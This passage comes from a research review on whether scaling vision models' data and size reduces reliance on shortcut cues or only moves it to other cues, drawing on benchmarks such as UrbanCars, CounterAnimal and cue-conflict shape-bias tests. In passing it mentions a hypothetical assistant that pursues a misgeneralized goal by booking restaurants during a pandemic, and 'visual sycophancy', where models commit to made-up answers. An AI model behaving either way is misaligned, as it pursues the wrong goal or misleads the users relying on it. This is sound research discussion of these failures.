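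Fang and colleagues tested whether captions make image encoders more robust by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained the same kind of encoder on these pictures with the text and again with ordinary class labels, and the text did not make it more robust. Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size and model size as explanations. Removing training pictures at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, and Radford and colleagues had found that the size of a CLIP model made no difference to effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the more diverse set of training pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes models trained on substantially more data as lying above the baseline. On this evidence, the extra data helps because it comes from a wider range of sources.

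More data from one source seems to improve worst-group accuracy, up to a point. Sarridis and colleagues' survey includes models trained on CommonPool, a collection of unfiltered web data. With 13 million, 128 million, 1 billion and 12.8 billion image-text pairs, the models' average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21.2%, 40.7%, 62.0% and 60.8%. The models with the least data scored only 3.8% on ImageNet, so much of the early gain probably came from learning to recognise objects at all. On CelebA, most of the gain came between 1 billion and 12.8 billion pairs, when accuracy rose from 52.7% to 82.1%.

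In the survey's most striking result about curation, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but their other figures don't support that. DFNDR-2B also uses "dataset reinforcement", which adds the outputs of other models to the training data. DFN-2B, a filtered dataset without reinforcement, averaged 62.8%, only about 9 points above the unfiltered one. DFNDR-2B also comes from the same paper as MobileCLIP2, the model family with the highest UrbanCars average, so the architecture may explain part of the gap.

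On UrbanCars, some curated datasets did no better than unfiltered ones. At a billion pairs, the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B tied at 62.0%, although the filtered set was 28 points ahead on CelebA. MetaCLIP2-2.5B, also curated, averaged 49.7% on UrbanCars, below the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. This may be because filters usually aren't designed to break shortcuts. A filter that keeps pictures whose captions describe them well could keep thousands of pickups in fields and very few in city streets.

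*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested curation that does target shortcuts. It fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on sets with a growing share of examples in which a shortcut misleads. Both models improved on types of shortcut absent from the fine-tuning data, so what they learned from the varied examples generalized. But both got worse on ordinary questions, perhaps because they had relied on shortcuts to answer them.

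### Evidence that larger models do better

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found a clearer benefit from model size. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits CLIP's internal representation of a picture into thousands of components, many of which correspond to a recognisable feature. They estimated how much each component contributed to the match between a picture and a class name, then looked for confident wrong matches in which some component contributed far more than it usually does for that class. They found more than 220 failures, including some involving shortcuts, words with two meanings such as "crane", and writing inside pictures.

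Dreyer and colleagues then tested how well CLIP models of different sizes ranked true pictures of a class above these misleading ones. Larger models consistently did better, though the failures persisted even in large models. The score depends only on the ranking, so a general lean towards one label doesn't lower it, whereas such a lean can lower worst-group accuracy. However, the models also differed in patch size (the size of the squares they divide a picture into), which can have a large effect. In Sarridis and colleagues' matched comparisons, performance on UrbanCars fell by 6.8 points when patch size increased from 16 to 32 pixels.

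Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) provide stronger evidence in *A^2*. They used DINOv2, a family of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions. They left each model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.7% with a model of 21 million parameters and 92.8% with one of 1.1 billion. The larger model also did better on all four of their other tests.

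*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports results for a model well beyond the survey's limit of 3.6 billion parameters. In its tests on CelebA, a classifier predicted a trait, such as whether a person was smiling. The largest model was more accurate for both men and women, and the gap in accuracy between them was smaller. However, the difference in how often the classifier predicted the trait for each sex did not change with scale. The paper attributes this to accurate models reproducing whatever association is in their labels.

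These results may differ from those on UrbanCars because of how the models learned the task. A linear classifier learns from labelled examples, including some in which the shortcut fails, and can pick out the useful part of a large model's richer output. A zero-shot model has only a caption, and in web data the word "pickup" may often appear with pictures of the countryside. But training a classifier can also add a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues found that linear classifiers were more vulnerable to spurious correlations than zero-shot models were. One classifier for skin cancer had learned to treat a reddish background as a sign that a mole was harmless. When the researchers added red to the pictures, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%.

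### Where large models direct their attention

Rammohan and colleagues also found a trend that seems to favour small models. A vision transformer summarises a picture by giving different weights, called attention, to different patches. The researchers measured how much of the last layer's attention fell inside a box drawn around the main object. In DINOv3, a newer self-supervised family, the share of attention on the bird in Waterbirds pictures was 76.7% for the model with 21 million parameters and 57.7% for the one with 6.7 billion. Smaller models did better in all five self-supervised families tested, but in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, the smallest model did worst.

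Larger self-supervised models have higher worst-group accuracy, which suggests that they don't rely more on the background than smaller ones do. They also locate the object well in earlier layers. In the DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion parameters, attention to the bird peaks at layer 32 of 40. After that, more of the attention goes to registers, which are extra slots that don't correspond to any part of the picture. The model may already have extracted the relevant information about the bird by then, so its last attention map is weak evidence about what its answer depends on.

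A cropping experiment by Rammohan and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They used the small model's attention to choose parts of each picture and showed the large model only those parts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 92.8% to 94.4%, so the background had still been reducing the large model's accuracy slightly. When they used the large model's own last layer to choose the crops, accuracy fell to 89.9%. Cropping with the small model improved worst-group accuracy on three of their five tests. The largest gain, from 52.4% to 64.6%, came on Spawrious M2M Hard, the test on which the large model had done worst. On MetaShift Animals, which has pictures of eight kinds of animal, cropping lowered worst-class accuracy from 75.9% to 70.8%, perhaps because it removed something useful.

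### Shape bias and its critics

Some of the best-known claims that scale makes vision more human concern shape bias. Robert Geirhos and other colleagues introduced the usual test in 2018. It uses cue-conflict pictures, in which software gives one object the texture of another, such as an airplane with the skin of an elephant. If a model labels $n_s$ of the pictures by shape and $n_t$ by texture, then

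$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

On tests of shape bias, people score about 96%. Most vision models scored between 20% and 30%, which suggested that they recognised objects by surface patterns that merely accompany the shape. In 2023, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters reached 87%, then the highest score recorded for a model. More data and longer training also seemed to help. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports a higher shape bias for CLIP models than for models trained on labels. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, found that the texture bias of a single CLIP model declined during training. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that the best models already matched or beat people's accuracy on distorted pictures,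 though the models and people made errors on different pictures.

However, shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right, which has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. In the real models tested in *FlexiViT* (2022), larger patches gave a higher shape bias mainly because the models recognised fewer textures. When Kim and colleagues stored models' parameters less and less precisely, shape bias rose while accuracy fell.

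The test pictures also have problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the added texture covers the background as well as the object, and brings in colours and pieces of outline. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' shapes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

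Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they shuffled small patches of the picture, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network kept 62% on the shuffled pictures after training with a modern recipe. Much of its weakness therefore came from how it was trained rather than from its size.

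*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests how models process shape without setting shape against texture. Each pair of pictures uses the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show one animal, such as a wolf, in the first picture and another, such as an elephant, in the second. A model gets credit only if it names both correctly, which it can't do from the tiles alone. A standard vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%, while a SigLIP model with the same type of image encoder and almost the same ImageNet accuracy scored 77.8%. The encoders are about the same size, so the difference must come from the training method or data. There is some evidence that data size matters. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), models trained on more data were more like people in how they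 pieced together objects from fragments of outline.

A small model now has a higher shape bias than the one with 22 billion parameters. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, on pictures that imitated a child's developing eyesight. The pictures were blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless at first and gradually became normal. The version most strongly tuned for shape had a shape bias of 94% after training on 280,000 pictures and 90% after training on 1.5 million, compared with 34% for ordinary training on the larger set. It was somewhat less accurate than the ordinary network, but a milder version with a shape bias of 70% was slightly more accurate. The development of contrast sensitivity mattered most, giving a shape bias of 73% when simulated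 alone, compared with 41% for the development of sharpness.

Lu and colleagues warn that a high score on cue-conflict pictures doesn't prove that a model recognizes objects by shape. Networks trained on repainted pictures score well on that test but do badly at spotting abstract shapes hidden in scenes. Their own network also found more of the hidden shapes than ChatGPT-4o did, 36% compared with 15%. So very large models do score high on shape bias, but those scores are weak evidence that size was necessary or that the models had stopped relying on texture.

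### Which kind of scale helps

Variety in the training data has the most consistent support as a way to reduce shortcut reliance. It accounts for most of the gain in effective robustness, which neither larger models nor more images from the same source improved. Models trained on more data have higher worst-group accuracy on both CelebA and UrbanCars, though some of that may also be due to variety. Larger models had higher worst-group accuracy when researchers trained a classifier on their output, but showed no reliable gain in zero-shot tests with two shortcuts. A change in training improved shape bias more in a small network than size had in a very large one. CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs, is an exception, because model size improves results there and data size does not.

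This mostly fits the idea that scale helps to the extent that shortcuts fail in the training data. Making a model larger doesn't add images of pickups on city streets to its training data, but a more varied dataset may contain many more of them. The 20-point gain on Waterbirds also counts against the claim that scale never reduces reliance on a shortcut. But each of these tests covers only the cues its makers thought of, and a model could improve on all of them while relying more on a cue that nobody has tested.

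## Whether reliance has shrunk or moved to other cues

A model that improves on a shortcut test may rely less on shortcuts in general, or it may have replaced one shortcut with another (redistribution). A single test isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because doing so requires comparing results for different cues.

### What would show redistribution

Suppose researchers test a small and a large model on photographs of animals. They alter one cue at a time, by repainting the animal's coat or moving the animal to an unusual scene, and record how many points of accuracy each model loses.

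| Broken cue | Small model's loss | Large model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 30 | 10 |
| Background | 10 | 30 |

The larger model loses less than the smaller one on the texture test and more on the background test, but the average loss is 20 points for both, so on these two cues scale has only redistributed reliance. Researchers who ran just one of the tests would report only the progress or only the decline.

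In symbols, let $r_k(f)$ be the accuracy that model $f$ loses when someone breaks shortcut $k$. Moving from model $f$ to model $g$ redistributes reliance if, for some pair of shortcuts $j$ and $k$,

$$r_j(g) < r_j(f) \quad \text{and} \quad r_k(g) > r_k(f)$$

Under this definition, total reliance can still fall. If the large model lost 12 points on the background test instead of 30, the average loss would fall from 20 to 11, and scale would have mostly reduced reliance while partly redistributing it. The claim that scale *only* redistributes reliance is stronger, because it requires increased reliance on some cues to offset reduced reliance on others.

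A model may also lose little accuracy because it was bad at the task to begin with. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested whether vision-language models judge an object's distance by how large it looks. As the farther of two objects grew, Molmo and NVILA got worse at identifying which was farther. Qwen could hardly judge depth even at the start, so its accuracy stayed near chance throughout.

A network can also rely on one cue when another is misleading. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) introduced UrbanCars, the test with cars pasted into scenes, and trained a ResNet-50 on pictures in which the background and a second object each matched the car 95% of the time. The network lost 15.3 points of accuracy when only the background conflicted with the car, 11.2 when only the object did, and 69.2 when both did. Testing only one conflicting cue at a time would have greatly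 understated the network's reliance on shortcuts.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses tests that weaken one cue as well as tests that set cues against each other. A model that follows texture when cues conflict may depend heavily on texture, or it may just be bad at recognising the object. Showing it the object with little texture, and then the texture with little of the object, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

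### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the usual tests overstate CLIP's robustness, because they were designed around the shortcuts of ImageNet models. They built the CounterAnimal dataset to expose CLIP's own shortcuts. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each of a set of animals in ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the wildlife site iNaturalist, removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. Then they had a small CLIP model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the open web dataset LAION, choose among all 1,000 class names for each picture. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background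 on which it was least accurate became the hard group.

The resulting dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model that Wang and colleagues used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. The researchers also counted backgrounds among the 100 LAION pictures that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, which fits the idea that the model had learned which scenes usually go with which animals.

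ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models from easy to hard pictures. A ViT-B/16 vision transformer dropped 10.0 points after training on ImageNet and 20.0 points after CLIP training on LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs. ImageNet models have an advantage because they trained on exactly these 1,000 classes, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, since a much larger CLIP model that did about as well as the ImageNet model on easy pictures still dropped 12.6 points.

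The table shows CLIP models trained on the same 2 billion pairs, from smallest to largest. The number after the slash is the patch size in pixels.

| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

More data of the same kind made little difference. When the training set grew from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs, the drop went from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Curation reduced the drop more, to 9.4 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered DataComp-1B, which was smaller than the drop for the largest LAION model.

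The drop nearly halved with model size, but errors on both easy and hard pictures also fell by about half. The smallest model in the table got 26.8% of easy and 46.8% of hard pictures wrong, and the largest got 12.4% and 23.0% wrong. Errors were 1.75 times as common on hard pictures for the smallest model and 1.85 times as common for the largest. Larger models fail less often on unusual backgrounds, but by this ratio they are no less affected by the change of background. Wang and colleagues report that larger models also have better effective robustness, so the answer depends on the measure. The raw drop is an especially poor measure for weak models. One trained on the smallest DataComp subset had a drop of 0.01 points because it named almost nothing correctly in either group.

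### How much of the drop comes from backgrounds

Choosing pictures that one CLIP model gets wrong puts that model, and probably related models, at a disadvantage, even if some of its mistakes have nothing to do with shortcuts. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. On the resulting test, CounterAnimal-I, the ranking reversed. The drop for the ImageNet ViT-B/16 rose from 10.0 to 18.4 points, while the drop for its CLIP counterpart fell from 20.0 to 16.5.

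They interpret the reversal as evidence that different training data teach different shortcuts. With ostriches, for example, the CLIP model did worst on pictures with water and the ImageNet model on pictures with rocks. If they are right, switching from ImageNet to web data shifted reliance from some backgrounds to others. But the way the pictures were selected could produce a reversal by itself, since each test is built from one model's mistakes. The size trend is also weaker on CounterAnimal-I, with drops of 16.5, 15.8, 12.7, 16.3 and 12.4 points in the order of the table. Some of the clean trend on the original test may be because large CLIP models share fewer mistakes with the small one used to select the pictures.

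The hard photographs may also be harder for reasons other than background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by cutting out each animal and putting it on plain gray. This should have closed the gap if backgrounds caused all of it, but for a CLIP ViT-L/14 the gap only shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) gives background an even smaller role. To test whether a wrong answer rested mainly on the animal or on its surroundings, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches of a picture, hid one group at a time from CLIP, and measured how much the match between the picture and the chosen name weakened. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but background accounted for similar shares of those errors, 6.2% and 7.3%. Background errors therefore explain only about 1.4 of the 14.5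 percentage points between the two error rates. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as labelling a jaguar as a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in viewpoint, pose and the size of the animal in the picture.

This method probably undercounts the effect of backgrounds. If a model labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear, the method attributes the error to the animal because the wrong label is based on the bear's shape, even though a snowy background might have led the model to the right answer. Cutting out the animals does account for this effect, and it removed 6.5 points of the gap, though cropping also made the animals more similar in size. On this evidence, backgrounds cause some of CounterAnimal's drop, but probably less than half.

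Agarwal and colleagues then built a test, COVAR, by using an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average. The share of errors due to background was 16.9% for LAION's ViT-L/14, 16.4% for ViT-H/14 and 17.8% for ViT-bigG/14. Accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 61.6% across these models, so the larger ones made about as many background errors as the smaller ones. The comparison covers only three models, and the editor may have distorted some of the objects. Still, the result casts doubt on how much of the CounterAnimal trend reflects less reliance on backgrounds.

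### Why the large survey found a different pattern

In the survey of 194 models, Sarridis and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was almost unrelated to model size and moderately related to data size, roughly the reverse of the results on CounterAnimal. The task probably explains part of the difference. On CounterAnimal, a model chooses among 1,000 names, many for similar animals, and larger models are better at fine distinctions. UrbanCars has only two answers, so fine distinctions matter less and the misleading scene matters more. The cut-out experiment supports this. Gray backgrounds raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 on UrbanCars from 87.2% to 100%, but left more than half of its gap on CounterAnimal.

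The data comparisons also cover different ranges. Wang and colleagues compared 400 million pairs with 2 billion from the same source. The survey's datasets differ in source and filtering and span a far wider range of sizes, so its correlation includes models trained on too little data to recognise much. Within the survey, going from 1 billion to 12.8 billion unfiltered pairs did not improve results on UrbanCars, which is closer to the CounterAnimal result.

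The disagreement about model size remains even among models trained on curated data, where Sarridis and colleagues still found a correlation of only 0.10 between model size and UrbanCars performance. But reliance has moved to other cues only if reliance on some cue has increased, and improvement on one test with none on another does not show that. Both teams took their CLIP models from the public OpenCLIP collection, so someone could compare the same models on both tests one by one.

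### Cues that people cannot see

Tests of backgrounds and textures depend on people noticing the cue. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that image processing and cameras leave in the pixels and that people rarely notice. Processing traces come from compression, resizing and sharpening, and camera traces from features such as the make, aperture and focal length. These traces can predict content because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, for instance, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

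On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression settings and image class was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. To test whether compression traces interfere with recognition, each test picture was classified by its nearest matches in a labelled collection. In one run, pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's compression settings, and in another, pictures of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the runs, which measures the interference, was larger for models trained on ImageNet-21k, across four architectures.

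A larger dataset can therefore make models more sensitive to a shortcut. That comparison alone doesn't show why, since the training recipes also differed slightly and both associations are weak. To control the association directly, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its pictures used that setting. Networks trained on data with stronger associations were more sensitive to compression. When the associations were very strong, accuracy fell on ordinary pictures and rose on test pictures with the same artificial pattern, as expected of a shortcut.

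The camera-trace experiments used three subsets of LAION, each with 6.4 million pictures, in which the association between camera settings and topic was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. CLIP models trained on the subset with the strongest association showed the most interference, and those trained on the weakest tended to show the least. Because the subsets were the same size, this difference came from the association and not from the amount of data. ImageNet-21k therefore suggests that a larger dataset may contain stronger shortcuts, but it isn't evidence that larger datasets always do.

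### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues found that methods for removing one shortcut often strengthen others. When they balanced the UrbanCars dataset so that background no longer predicted the type of car, the network stopped losing accuracy on unusual backgrounds, but its accuracy drop on unusual second objects grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points. Balancing the data by object instead increased the drop on unusual backgrounds from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Balancing discards many images, which could have contributed to these larger drops, but a method that reweights the images instead also increased the drop on unusual second objects, to 26.9 points.

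Their results on ImageNet are weaker evidence. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark, and adding one to test pictures makes models more likely to answer "carton". Training on repainted pictures reduced reliance on texture, but a watermark then raised carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures. Training on pictures with watermarks greatly reduced the effect of watermarks, while the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds rose only from 5.19 points to 5.34.

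Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite pattern, which they say contradicts the earlier paper. They added one layer to each of several already trained models and trained that layer to hide compression settings while keeping the rest of the model's output similar. The layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera traces, which it had not been trained on. Recognition stayed as good or improved slightly. When they instead reduced sensitivity during training, by blurring pictures and altering their colours, a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

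The two findings are compatible if some cues depend on the same information and others do not. Compression, resizing and camera traces all depend on fine pixel detail, so a model that discards this detail loses all of them. A city street and a traffic light separately predict the same label, so when the street stops being informative, training still rewards the model for using the traffic light. Stojnić and colleagues also did not test whether their models came to rely more on visible backgrounds or objects, though the better accuracy on sketches suggests that any such shift did little harm there.

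Reducing reliance on one shortcut doesn't have to strengthen another, even on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues trained several final layers on one shared network, each on pictures with a different cue altered, and another layer to weight their outputs. The accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points for background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. However, this method only works on shortcuts that someone has already identified.

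### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues explain which cue a network chooses by two properties. As Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define them, a cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label in training, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A large patch of snow is more available than the outline of a small bear. They generated data with one shortcut and one core cue, which belongs to the task, and measured

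$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The optimal classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent, because the shortcut carries information. A positive bias means that a network uses it more than the optimal classifier does.

The core cue was right 90% of the time. When the researchers made the shortcut much stronger in the input, networks preferred it even if it was right only 85% of the time. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer created it. For a simple network of this kind, and with several approximations, Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for which of two cues the network is more sensitive to. It is more sensitive to cue 1 when

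$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2$$

where $a$ is a cue's availability and $\mu$ is a number that grows with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$. By this rule, the weaker cue wins once it is about 24% more available.

The same happens with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures, and it relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Its accuracy on birds in the wrong setting improved when they enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or took the colour out of it. Availability may also explain a result in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026). In a pool of real photographs, the larger-looking of two objects was the closer one in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear size difference. But as the farther object in a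 test scene grew, models became more likely to call it the closer one. Apparent size is a poor guide to distance but is easy to extract. However, the models' training data may contain a stronger association between size and distance than this pool did.

Adding more LAION pairs hardly changes the predictivity of snow for polar bears, because the association between them stays roughly the same, although curation can change it. A larger model may be able to extract cues that a smaller one misses, such as a distant animal's outline, which makes the intended cue more available. But a larger model could also rely more on the shortcut. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut, whereas Yue and colleagues' deeper networks learned to respond to the obstacle in the braking task. Both experiments used artificial tasks, so neither settles what happens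 in large vision models.

The cue a model relies on can also change quickly with new data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on pictures of nine kinds of object, with each kind shown against its own background colour in 80% of the pictures. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 69.7% on pictures with the same pattern of colours and 68.3% when the colours were misleading. Fine-tuning raised the first score to 95.7% and lowered the second to 0.8%. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of varied images had enabled the model to recognise the objects without using background colour, but did not stop it from relying on colour as soon as colour became predictive.

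### Does scale only redistribute reliance?

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same models on several cues. Li and colleagues did this for models trained in different ways, including pairs that differ mainly in size. The table gives each result for a base-size vision transformer and then for a large one. The carton column shows how much a watermark raises accuracy on cartons, and the other columns show the loss in points. Lower numbers mean less reliance on the shortcut in every column. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, and SWAG learns from 3.6 billion Instagram images.

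| Training | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | Texture, repainted photos | Texture, art and other renditions | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 6.7 → 6.1 | 26 → 34 | 62.6 → 61.4 | 50.4 → 53.2 | 5.4 → 6.5 |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 4.6 → 4.4 | 24 → 22 | 65.2 → 62.5 | 47.1 → 36.5 | 4.5 → 3.5 |
| SWAG, linear classifier | 7.8 → 5.7 | 18 → 6 | 67.3 → 60.3 | 19.8 → 10.2 | 10.4 → 7.3 |
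| SWAG, fine-tuned | 5.4 → 3.2 | 24 → 20 | 67.0 → 63.5 | 29.6 → 12.3 | 4.4 → 2.9 |

With ordinary training on ImageNet labels, the larger model did better on some cues and worse on others, which is a redistribution of reliance. It was also slightly less accurate overall. In the other three rows, the larger model did better on every measure. If size could only move reliance from one cue to another, some of those measures should have gotten worse. MAE was trained only on ImageNet images, so broader data can't fully explain the improvement. But each row compares only one pair of models, and several of the differences are small.

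Reliance shifted between cues more clearly when the training data changed. Among base-size models, SWAG with a linear classifier lost 19.8 points on art and other renditions, compared with 50.4 for the model trained on ImageNet labels. But it lost more from misleading backgrounds, 10.4 points against 5.4. SEER, a convolutional network pretrained on a billion Instagram images, relied less on watermarks than the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels, but more on background and on texture in repainted photographs. OpenAI's large CLIP model, however, lost less on every measure than a large transformer trained on ImageNet labels, though only slightly less on repainted photographs.

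A similar shift appears in models that answer questions about pictures. *To See or To Please* (2026) sorted their behaviour into types, including language shortcuts, in which a model bypasses the picture, and visual sycophancy, in which it uses the picture but still commits to a made-up answer. Between the Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% of cases, visual sycophancy rose from 46.9% to 55.2%, and accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. The larger model clearly failed in different ways, but this is not strictly redistribution, because making up an answer is a type of failure and not a cue.

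There is good evidence that changes in training data move some reliance to other cues, and some evidence that increases in model size do too. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that scale *only* moves reliance. Larger models sometimes rely less on every cue tested, and no study here shows losses on other cues fully cancelling the gains from size. Whether reliance shrinks or moves seems to depend on which cues are predictive in the training data and which the model can easily extract.

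Reliance may still have moved to a cue nobody has tested. Cropping the object out of its surroundings is a partial check, because it removes every cue in them, including untested ones. If this helped larger models less, their total reliance on misleading surroundings would be shrinking. The test would still miss shortcuts within the object, such as its texture or traces left by the camera.

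## What counts as a genuinely novel shift

The pessimistic and optimistic arguments both depend on how often deployed models will encounter situations unlike anything in training. That depends on what counts as "unlike", because two pictures can be similar by one standard and very different by another.

Without a fixed standard for novelty, pessimists and optimists can both explain away results that count against them. A pessimist can say that a model coped with a change because the training data must have contained something similar, and an optimist can blame a failure on data that were not broad enough. A fair test needs a shift that researchers have good reason to call novel before they see how models do on it.

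### Novel to the data, the model or the designer

Suppose fog settles on the harbour, and none of the training photographs shows fog. The fog is novel relative to the dataset, but how much it harms performance depends on what the model learned. A model that uses hull outlines will still recognise nearby boats, while one that relies on an orange sky loses its cue completely. The fog is therefore a much larger shift relative to the second model's learned features than to the first's.

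Now suppose that a dozen of the photographs did show fog and nobody noticed. An engineer who tested the model on foggy pictures would think the fog was a novel shift, but it would be novel only relative to her expectations. She could discover this by checking all 2,000 photographs by eye, which nobody can do with 400 million.

People are poor judges of which changes will be large for a model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks generalised to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations but not to new colours, even though many people would have guessed that colour was the easier change.

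A model trained in stages also has more than one training set. In Shah and colleagues' hypothetical case, the assistant that keeps booking restaurants during a pandemic could have been trained on plenty of text about epidemics, even though every meeting it was rewarded for booking took place in person. The pandemic would then be familiar from the text but absent from the reward data. For questions about goals, the reward data may be the set that matters, though it is usually much smaller.

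### How blur and noise became familiar

ImageNet-C, a 2019 test, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet pictures at five strengths. ImageNet's training pictures were mostly clean, so a model that did well on the damaged pictures had generalized to something new.

Datasets scraped from the web include many shaky, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web dataset LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found pictures that looked like the test's. Because training data has changed since the test was made, a web-trained model with a high score on ImageNet-C may have generalized well, or it may simply have learned from blurred pictures. The same doubt applies to the 2021 finding that the best models matched people on distorted pictures, since some of those models had also trained on web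 images.

### Removing near-copies, then whole styles

One way to separate the two explanations is to take the familiar pictures out of the training data and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this for tests that include ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. For each test picture $t_i$, they found how close the most similar picture in a training set $D$ was:

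$$s_i = \max_{x \in D} s(t_i, x)$$

Here $s$ compares two pictures by the features a CLIP model extracts from them. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches with no close match in its training data, but up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate.

For each sketch, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the sketches no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to reach about 14%, so CLIP kept roughly 31 points of its 36-point advantage.

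This is good evidence that CLIP had not merely memorised near-copies of the test images. But the deletion was narrow. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, similar sketches of dogs were removed, while sketches of cats and chairs stayed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said they were not measuring performance on a truly unfamiliar kind of picture, because that would require defining what counts as a sketch and removing every one.

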